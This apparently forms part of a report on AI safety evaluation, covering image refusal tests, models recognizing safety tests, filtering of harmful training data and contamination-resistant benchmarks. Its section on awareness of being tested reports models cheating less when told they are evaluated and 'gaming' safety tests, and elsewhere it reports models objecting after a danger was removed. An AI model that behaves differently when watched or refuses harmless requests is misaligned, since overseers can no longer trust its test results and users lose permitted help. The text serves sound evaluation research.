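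The same study shows how often a model can miss a familiar kind of hazard. When asked to describe any hazard in a picture, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B failed badly on 495 of 1,114 images. In 70.7% of those failures, or nearly a third of the whole test, it overlooked a violation, often calling the scene safe. The larger Kimi K2.5 failed on 304 images. In over half of those failures it described a plausible hazard that didn't match the real one, and in another 31% it raised a false alarm at a safe site. On a test with only dangerous scenes, scored by whether the model raised any alarm, Kimi would get credit for many of its wrong answers.

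Li and Liu measured this kind of accidental success directly. Across 12,459 graded results from eleven models, 29.8% had the right level of caution but missed or misreported an important part of the reason. Only 9.8% had both the right response and adequate evidence for it. On average, the models scored about 71 out of 100 each for finding the relevant words and objects, but only 44 for explaining how the two were related. In the bleach example, a model with this weakness would read both labels and interpret the question correctly but miss that mixing the products is dangerous.

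Li and Liu acknowledge that a model may make up its account of its evidence afterwards, so the altered scenarios are a useful second check. They show whether a model stops objecting when the danger is removed. Among the scenarios with such an edit, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 77.9% of the originals as unsafe. In a quarter of those cases it still warned or refused after the edit, which suggests that it was reacting to something other than the danger. LLaVA-OneVision nearly always stopped objecting when it should have, but it had recognized only 31.5% of the originals as unsafe. A count of refusals alone would miss both Claude's unneeded objections and LLaVA-OneVision's low recognition rate.

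The text of a request can also reveal the danger. If a user shows a picture of a weapon and types a request that names it, a model can refuse without using the picture. VLSBench uses requests that don't reveal what the image shows. In the SDEval experiments, each of the 13 open models refused or warned on fewer than 15% of the unaltered VLSBench items, while the four commercial models did so on 38% to 59%. A high refusal rate on a test with more explicit requests may therefore be weak evidence of how a model responds when only the picture is dangerous.

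A tester can check for both problems with little extra work. They can run the requests without their images to see how many refusals depend on the text alone. They can also ask a neutral question about each image, in a separate conversation, to see whether the model recognizes what matters in it. The tester can then report the refusal rate for recognized images only and list the others as untested. Li and Liu's test still carries some risk of contamination because they built it from 9,399 records in publicly available safety datasets.

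### Awareness of being tested

Developers now measure how often a model recognizes a safety test, using several methods that give very different numbers. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes an audit in which one model acts out about 1,450 scenarios with the model under test, twice each, and another model judges the transcripts. Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. That rate was substantially higher than for earlier models.

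A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity on a prompt describing an AI being tested and on a matching prompt describing an ordinary conversation, then used the difference as a direction that represents "test". They made two more directions similarly, one for monitored output and one for an agent that behaves differently when observed, and scored parts of each transcript against all three. Separately, they asked Sonnet 5 at the end of a transcript how likely it was that the conversation had been an evaluation.

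Both measures could distinguish real use of Anthropic's coding tool from conversations that another model had entirely made up. The internal measure couldn't separate real coding sessions from audits based on them, and the model's own ratings couldn't separate real use from invented tasks run on a real computer system. More realistic material evidently makes a test harder to recognize, although neither measure is reliable enough to show that the model noticed nothing. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

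For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter definition. A transcript counted only if a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) reports from the system card that 43% of audit transcripts met the definition, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with Sonnet 5's 6%, which counts only what the model wrote. As cheema points out, they also don't show whether awareness made the model's choices safer or less safe, or by how much. A tester would need to know both to correct a safety score.

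In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether telling a model it is being evaluated changes its behaviour, using a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of ordinary runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 often guesses that it is in a test without being told, its scores will look better than its behaviour in use. The study was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

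In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test while working.

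The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added reveals that a test is under way, and the words "agent behaviour" come close to naming what it measures. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests that this second hint could explain most of the line's effect. A model will look safer than it is if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, but may look less safe if it guesses wrongly. Wrong guesses seem especially likely in image tests, because so many benchmarks use pictures to test perception. A model that takes the photograph of the two bottles for a reading exercise may just read out the labels.

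None of these studies used refusal tests on images, so the size of the effect on such tests is unknown. But the ability to recognize tests is spreading quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

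Training data probably contributes to this. A model with a recent cutoff may have been trained on papers, system cards and forum posts that describe how safety tests work, even if a filter removed every test item. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers also filter out descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods before training. The argument is mostly conceptual so far, and Cam wants more experiments before formally recommending the practice.

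Rewriting a test to defeat memorization can make it easier to recognize as a test. SDEval's strongest change presents the request as lettering in an image instead of typed text. Real users seldom have a reason to do this, and researchers have described the technique publicly since 2023, so a model with a later cutoff is more likely to have been trained on those descriptions. Photographs and questions from ordinary use are harder to recognize as tests, but few involve the rare and serious dangers that a refusal test most needs to cover.

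## Removing harmful material, and tests of dangerous capability

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests. Developers can also remove harmful material before the model trains on it. Some of that material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess. Other material is legal but could teach a model a dangerous skill, and developers remove it in the hope that the model can't give dangerous help even when it fails to refuse.

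### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Web corpora contain illegal and hateful material because crawlers copy pages without screening them, and the corpora are too large for people to check. LAION-5B links to more than 5.8 billion images, which would take one person about 185 years to view at one per second without breaks. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, but even filters that work well can leave thousands of harmful images. If one image in 100,000 were illegal and a filter caught 95% of those, about 2,900 would remain.

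LAION, the non-profit that built the corpus, had used such filters. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the corpus still included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online abuse. He told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had noticed problematic content but could not get anyone to act. His team submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognizes known abuse images. According to 404 Media, the team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them.

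Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had thought image generators produced abusive pictures by combining what they learned from adult pornography and harmless photographs of children. Thiel's finding meant that some generators had also trained on a corpus containing links to real abuse images. The corpus also matters for models that answer in text, because OpenCLIP's developers trained vision encoders on its English part.

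LAION replied, correctly, that its datasets contain only links to images, but developers have to download the images to train on them. LAION withdrew the corpus, and the Stanford report recommended that developers also withdraw image generators trained on it where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway later removed one such generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

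In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion pairs. Two child-protection organizations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023, so nobody had to open a suspect file. It removed 2,236 matching links, or 0.000038% of the corpus, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed.

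LAION objected that Stanford had told the press before telling LAION, which delayed the removal. It also argued that 2,236 is an upper limit, since many of the links are probably dead, and that the count refutes claims of many thousands.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. LAION matched exact hashes, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses an image, so it could find only copies identical to a listed file. The two organizations' lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so without Thiel's much shorter list LAION would have missed at least 1,089, almost half. The total includes only known files that LAION found, and the corpus may well have contained illegal images that were on no list.

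LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and it recommended that other dataset makers obtain hash lists. It also removed about 65 million other pairs that a classifier rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. That is about 29,000 pairs for every matched link. A stricter version of the corpus leaves out 176 million pairs, including most of the pornography.

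### Hateful text in a larger corpus

Hateful material is harder to define than abuse images, and no organization keeps a list of it. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used a text classifier to compare LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a later English corpus of about 2 billion pairs. They sampled 3.2 million pairs from the smaller corpus and 12 million from the larger one. The classifier estimated separate probabilities that each alt-text was hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. The "hate content rate" is the share of alt-texts for which at least one probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.

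The rate was higher in the larger corpus at every threshold. A later version of the study, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), reports the same result and finds that hateful text was the most common of the three categories in both corpora.

This doesn't show that size itself makes a corpus more hateful. Birhane and colleagues suspect that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl when it expanded to 2 billion pairs. A random sample of a corpus should have about the same rate of hateful content as the whole, just as the gender associations in Google DeepMind's experiment stayed the same from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs. The larger corpus will still contain many more hateful pairs.

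The measure also does not cover the images. It counts a racist cartoon with neutral alt-text as clean, and it might count a museum's description of a racist poster as hateful.

Birhane and colleagues also compared CLIP models trained on the two corpora. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) recounts their finding that some large models trained on the 2-billion corpus were 65% more likely to label Black men as "criminal", and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, than models trained on the smaller corpus. For some smaller models, the larger corpus made these labels less likely. A developer therefore can't predict a model's bias from the size of its corpus and has to test the model. The 2025 study also annotates the people in all of LAION-400M, so later audits of that corpus need not rely on samples.

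### Personal data in public corpora

Filters for personal data have similar gaps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public corpus of 12.8 billion image-text pairs taken from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. The audit found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés.

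CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces. In their own tests, the face detector they chose found about 91% of faces, slightly fewer than a commercial alternative. Hong and colleagues estimate that, across the dataset's billions of images, the detector missed at least 100 million real faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the published face coordinates make the detected faces easy to extract.

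Models trained on images with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance, either from faces the blurring missed or from other clues in the pictures. A tester therefore can't assume that a model trained on blurred data is unable to infer such traits from a photograph.

Harmful material is hard to remove completely once a corpus is public. Like LAION-5B, CommonPool is a table of links, and users had downloaded it and its smaller versions over 2.2 million times. If its makers delete a link, the image remains in every copy already downloaded and in the training data of any model built on it.

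### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

Removing dangerous knowledge from training data has a different aim, which is to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with text models in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself, so that they could study the method without handling dangerous material.

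Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pre-training corpus, stayed in without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

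O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter used only the list of terms and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the finishing phase. The weak filter added the classifier in the finishing phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase to 4.96%.

They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on it, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that compares the probability the model gives each answer without showing it the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on general tests showed no clear loss.

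### How long the effect lasts

The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. When a developer suppresses knowledge after training, someone with access to the weights can usually recover it within a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it.

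One study compared filtering harmful material out of the training data with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working even when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

Still, 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP paper reports a cost of more than $200,000 for its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might require scarcer expertise.

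The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with a supplied passage.

The low WMDP-Bio scores also warrant caution because the filter's list of terms came from documents that the test's makers had collected. The filter was therefore aimed at the subjects the test covers, and related knowledge described in other terms might have survived without affecting the score.

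The experiment used no images, and filtering would be harder for multimodal models. A text filter would keep a detailed diagram if its caption were vague. If a developer used unfiltered image-text pairs to connect an encoder to a backbone trained on filtered data, this further training might teach the model some of what the filter had removed.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open model. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story, Moonshot removed it from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

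The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability intact. InternetUA reports that, according to Moonshot, the new model still outperforms its predecessor at cyberattacks. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge that appears in only a few specialized documents is probably easier to remove.

Moonshot may also have acted too late in training for the effect to last. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in post-training. If so, the base could still contain whatever it learned about hacking during pre-training. The 81% describes the model as Moonshot trained it, and someone might exceed that score by training the public weights further, which is the kind of test O'Brien and colleagues ran.

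### What removal may cost

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered toxic text out of the training data and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The studies suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to some extent to resist it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect this applies to tendencies, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, but not to precise scientific knowledge. A model needs no special information to be rude, but it can't explain a technical procedure it never learned. The distinction fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis.

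Removing harmful images probably makes a model worse at recognizing what they show. If a developer removes every picture of a violent group's symbol, including news photographs whose captions name the group, the model is no better prepared to recognize that symbol than one that first appeared after its training data was collected. A website that uses the model to find extremist posts may then miss those that show the symbol. None of the studies above measured this loss, but it follows from what is known about concept frequency.

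The developer could reduce the loss by keeping pairs whose text explains what the symbol means, or by adding a small labelled set during post-training. But developers can't lawfully keep images of child sexual abuse for training. Hash lists can identify copies of known images without a model that recognizes them, but they can't identify new images.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers need to test a finished model for dangerous capabilities to find out what it could help someone do, whether or not they removed dangerous material from its training data.

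The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the few such tests that use images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, made it with the Center for AI Safety. Its multiple-choice questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and 172 of the 279 require an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Its makers restrict access to the questions, which helps keep them out of training data.

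The images make the test more realistic, because laboratory workers often have to judge results by eye. A text-only score therefore measures a much narrower ability. The Beam report gives results only for the questions without images and warns readers not to treat these results as scores on the full test.

Experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT and 21.1% on its text-only part. Anthropic treats any model that reaches the experts' average as having a notable capability, and all of its recent models score far above that. The table also uses *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's earlier results. The last column gives scores from a new version of the testing software, which lets newer models reason before they answer.

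| Who took the test | Score, earlier software | Score, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.1% | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Not reported | 58% |

Scores rose by 9 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and have hardly changed since. The update reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. With 279 questions, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test can no longer rank these models.

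A model that outscores experts on a multiple-choice test may still be unable to replace one. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on longer exercises gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. They reported overconfident plans and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew the subject could catch these errors, but others tended to carry them forward. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure this weakness, because it supplies the possible answers and ends after one choice.

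Results for the newer Mythos 5.2 are also mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of biologists used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### Why contamination overstates danger

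A leaked test item raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, just as it does on a chart-reading test. The higher score makes the model look more dangerous, whereas a leaked refusal test usually makes it look safer.

The extra points would mean little in practice. Someone with a different failed experiment needs a model that can work out what went wrong, and a memorized answer doesn't show that it can.

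The VCT is less likely to leak than a public test such as WMDP-Bio because access to it is restricted, although any images taken from published papers could still be in the training data. Two other biology tests that Anthropic uses are better protected because they rely on unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. For one of them, Anthropic can also compare the models with 57 people who attempted the same task.

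If a test overstates a model's danger, the developer may restrict the model unnecessarily. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was concerned about abilities that could be used for both research and harm. The block presumably also affected many students and researchers with harmless questions. A developer would not want to impose such a restriction just because a model had memorized test answers.

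### What makes a model look less dangerous than it is

Refusals are the most obvious cause of a score that is too low, so Anthropic ran its expert exercises and some of its automated tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1. Even that version sometimes refused or performed poorly on a small fraction of the tasks.

An early cutoff can have the same effect. If a model's training data ends in March and researchers publish a new laboratory technique in June, the model will fail questions about the technique without search, and the tester will record a low capability. A user who gives the model the June paper may still get competent help with the technique. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues similarly lacked the knowledge but could use it when it was in the prompt.

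A model may also fail an image question only because it can't identify a new laboratory instrument in the photograph. A tester can check for this by asking each failed question again with the object named.

The test should therefore allow the tools a real user would have. Participants in Anthropic's expert exercises generally had web search and research tools. O'Brien and colleagues fairly object that a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model, so the model adds little. But finding a paper is easier than understanding it, and a model that explains the paper may save a beginner weeks. A tester can measure what the model adds by comparing people who have both the model and search with people who have only search.

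For open models, the tester also has to consider that others can train the model further. A filtered model's low score is much stronger evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability if the score stays low after thousands of steps of training on relevant text, even with useful passages in the prompt.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If leaked items raise a model's score by 12 points and the lack of search lowers it by 12, the score looks accurate despite both errors. Unpublished questions remove only the error from leaked items, so the model also needs search tools.

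Underestimating a model's danger is also harder to correct than overestimating it if the developer has released the weights. The developer can relax restrictions later but can't recall the copies, so a low score needs stronger evidence than a high one.

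## Tests a model cannot have seen

Decontamination filters and the checks that testers run afterwards both miss some leaked items. Testers can avoid much of this problem by using items that were never available for training. They usually create the items after the model's training cutoff, keep them private, or use a program to generate new ones for each run.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
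|---|---|---|---|
| Items made after the cutoff | The model can't have trained on them, if the dates are right | Constant renewal, and scores that are hard to compare over time | A new item may reuse old material, and the next model may train on it |
| Private items | Crawlers can't copy them from the web | Outsiders can't check the questions | The source material may be public, and providers of commercial models receive every item |
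| Items generated for each run | The exact item is almost certainly new | Someone has to write the generator and check what it produces | The model may have practised on the same template |

### Items made after the cutoff

A live benchmark is a test that its makers regularly update with recent material. LiveBench, a text benchmark, draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its makers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test changes roughly every six months, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind record scores.

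If the test's makers add only new questions and drop the oldest first, a model whose training data ended two months ago could have trained on up to two-thirds of the current test, while one whose data ended six months ago could have trained on none of it. The tester therefore has to check the dates for every model.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that renewing a test takes a lot of work and makes progress hard to track. If one model scores 70% in March and its successor scores 75% in September, the September questions may be easier. Running the older model on the September questions would show whether they are, provided the developer still offers that model.

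### How MMBench-Live renews an old test

*MMBench-Live* describes a program that automates most of this work. The program starts from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding with 20 tasks, such as reading text and judging where objects are.

The program first writes a description of each task, with its purpose, format and example questions. A model also looks through a sample of the old images for recurring features that aren't part of the task's definition. For example, many of MMBench's questions about spatial relations use maps, so the new version should have maps too.

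Next, the program collects images from chosen websites, Google's image search and recent uploads to Flickr. For each search query, a judge model looks at the first ten results. If it accepts fewer than seven, another model rewrites the query to avoid the problems in the rejected images. After three rounds at most, the program uses the latest query and the judge filters the results one by one.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash then write candidate questions, each with an answer and a plan for working it out from the image. Software tools carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating depth or reading text. A language model that is not given the image answers the question using a written account of the tools' findings. The program keeps the question only if the two answers match.

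This procedure makes it harder for a model to confirm its own misreading of a picture, but errors remain. In one picture of toy cars in a tilted grid, the tools located every car correctly, but the language model then mistook a row for a diagonal and approved a wrong answer.

One update produced about 5,900 items in one to two hours and cost about $30. *MMBench-Live* estimates that making a similar set by hand would cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. People checked random samples and found 96.06% of the answers correct. If that rate holds throughout, about 230 items have wrong answers and a perfect model would score about 96%. The six models tested scored between 74% and 83%, so these errors matter little for comparing them, but they would matter for models near the top of the scale.

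### Does the new test rank models like the old one?

When *MMBench-Live* averages each model's scores over all tasks, the correlation between the old and new tests is 0.89. With only six models, this estimate is rough, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.99. The rank correlation is 0.83, which means that at least three models changed rank.

The correlation is only 0.52 when each model's score on each task counts separately. Squaring that gives 0.27, so the old task scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. A developer can use the new test to see roughly which models are stronger, but shouldn't compare a new score for spatial relations directly with old ones.

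The choice of models that build the test also affects the ranking. In a second version, Qwen models replaced GPT-5 Mini in describing the tasks and collecting the images:

| Model tested | Built with GPT-5 Mini | Built with Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.10% | 79.97% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.04% | 80.81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.41% | 82.45% |

The top three models reversed order, yet the correlation with the old test was slightly higher, at 0.91. A high correlation across six models is evidently a poor guide to how the best ones rank.

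### What a one-year window leaves open

*MMBench-Live* limits its Google searches to images uploaded within the past year. It describes no such limit for the chosen websites and describes the Flickr uploads only as recent.

A year is also too long for many current models. A search in January 2026 could return an image uploaded in January 2025. That image is newer than Llama 3.2-Vision, but it could be in the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which runs to July 2025) or GPT-6 Astra (crawled until about May 2026). An image may also be older than its upload date, as when someone scans a family photograph or reposts a picture from another site. A tester should start the window where the model's training data ends and run a reverse image search for earlier copies.

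*MMBench-Live* also reports a check for memorized questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered each question in its original wording and in a paraphrase, then judged whether each answer was correct. The probability it gave to that judgement measured its confidence. A model that has memorized a question should be more confident about the original wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap in confidence was 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for the new items.

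Both gaps are statistically significant, but Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorized the new questions, because other models generated them after its release. About half of the gap on the old test could therefore have another cause, such as paraphrases that read less naturally. Memorization also doesn't easily explain the gap of about 0.04 on three sets of items with edited pictures. The check is suited to finding memorized wording, but it doesn't show whether a model has trained on the image, and it misses memorized answers that the model gives regardless of how the question is phrased.

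### New documents can hold old knowledge

A document published after the cutoff may contain nothing new to the model. For example, a news story published today may mention that a footballer has played for his club since 2015. The model could answer a newly written question about his club from older training data.

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) dates the facts it tests using Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with a start date. For example, one entry links Lionel Messi to Inter Miami through the relation "member of sports team". The program looks for entries whose object changed after a model's cutoff and checks that the new value differs from the old one. It then finds a later version of a Wikipedia article that mentions both the subject and the new object.

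The model receives this article with the question. In the multiple-choice version, it chooses among the current answer, the outdated one, an unrelated one and "Unknown". People who checked a sample found about 97% of the answers correct.

Most models did worse on changes that happened after their cutoff, even though the answer was in the article. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. Part of the drop may instead occur because the article contradicts what the model learned in training, which may make the model more likely to choose the old answer. For changes before the cutoff, the two agree. The later score may therefore understate how well the model reads a text about something unfamiliar.

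Dating the fact is clearly better than dating the document, but the start date can also mislead. If the winner of a November election takes office in January, Wikidata would date the new office-holder from January, but a model whose training data ended in December may already have learned the result.

What a test measures determines how much of each item must be new. A test of current knowledge needs new facts, but a chart-reading test can use familiar country names as long as the figures and the answer are new.

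### Why pretending not to know makes a poor forecasting test

A forecasting test needs questions whose outcomes the model can't have learned. The safest method is to record the model's predictions and wait for the events, which can take months. It would be much quicker to ask about past events and tell the model to pretend the date is earlier.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested this shortcut on models from 2024. In one task they asked for the exact dates of about 300 events that nobody could have predicted, such as disasters, and told the model to assume a date shortly before each event. They counted only events whose dates the model gave correctly when asked directly. A correct date under the pretence is a leak, because nobody could have known it at the time. These are the leak rates when the assumed date was one week before the event:

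| Model | Assumed date only | Told not to use later information | Told to check its answer for later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

These questions are slightly artificial, since each one describes an event that supposedly hasn't happened yet. In another task, closer to real forecasting, the model had to predict the share prices of seven large American technology companies a year ahead. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction within 3% of the real price as a leak. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leak rate from 86.6% to 7.2%, and some of the remaining leaks could be lucky guesses.

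But GPT-4o's predictions also became much less sensible. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, more than most of these shares cost at the time. The model apparently avoided the prices it had memorized by giving implausible numbers. A tester who used this method could overestimate a model's forecasting ability if the model recalls the outcome, or underestimate it if the model avoids the right answer.

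Newer models also have this problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests nine models on 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, some resolved before each model's cutoff and some after. It concludes that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't make the two groups equivalent. Qian and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5, whose accuracy barely changed when they told it to answer as if on a past date.

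Images can make it harder to test forecasting on past events. If a tester shows a model satellite images of a 2023 hurricane and asks where it will reach land, the model may recognize the storm from its shape and the coastline, and recall the answer.

A tester who can't wait can turn off search and test the model on events that happened between its last training date and the test. This gives a fair result immediately, but there are few such events for a newly released model. OpenAI, for example, was still collecting data for Astra four weeks before its release in the EU.

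### Private tests

Older image benchmarks often published the images but kept the answers on a server that scored each submission. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, gives ImageNet and COCO as examples. A developer could still train on the images, so stricter private tests also hide the images and questions. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test restricts access to its questions.

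Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping a test private blocks only one of five ways in which a model can get an answer without using the ability being tested:

- The item itself is in the training data. Keeping it private prevents this, as long as nobody leaks it.
- The training data contains the source of the item. A private question about a chart from a published paper is of little use if the paper states the answer.
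- The question asks for a prediction, but the outcome became known before training ended.
- The item is new, but the model has trained on so many of the same type that it can follow a familiar pattern.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for instance on the web or in a file on the test machine.

Testing a commercial model can also expose private items, because the tester usually sends every item in full to the provider, which may log it and later use it for training. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with a school exam, where candidates can remember only some of the questions. Testers can run an open model such as Llama 3.2-Vision on their own computers, without sending the items to a provider.

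Readers also have to trust whoever owns the test. The research organization Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, private. But according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. This matters when comparing OpenAI's models with others, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

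Errors may also last longer when few people can read the questions. Only twelve of FrontierMath's problems are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed mistakes in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions but publishing what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. The US standards agency NIST comes fairly close to this with its tests of face recognition software. It keeps the test images secret, often even after an evaluation ends, but publishes its protocols and detailed results. It is also useful to publish part of a test and keep a comparable part private. If a model does much better on the public part, its developer may have trained it on that part.

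Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a test in a form that models can answer but can't easily train on. A benchmark's makers would release the intermediate numbers that a model computes while reading a question, instead of the question's text. The model can continue from these numbers to an answer, but ordinary training needs the words. The proposal is for text tests, and one difficulty is that a model that can answer a question from these numbers might also be able to repeat the question.

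### Tests generated for each run

A program can also generate new items every time someone runs the test. Suppose it draws a bar chart of twelve countries, each with a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the model has to count the bars taller than Norway's. There are 100¹², or 10²⁴, possible sets of values, so the model has almost certainly never trained on that exact chart. The program can compute the right answer from the values it generated. It doesn't matter much if a provider logs the charts, since the tester can discard them after one use.

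Scores on freshly generated questions vary more than scores on a fixed test. A model that is right 80% of the time will often score two points higher or lower on a new set of 400 questions, just by chance. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same set and save the program's random seed, the number it uses to recreate that set.

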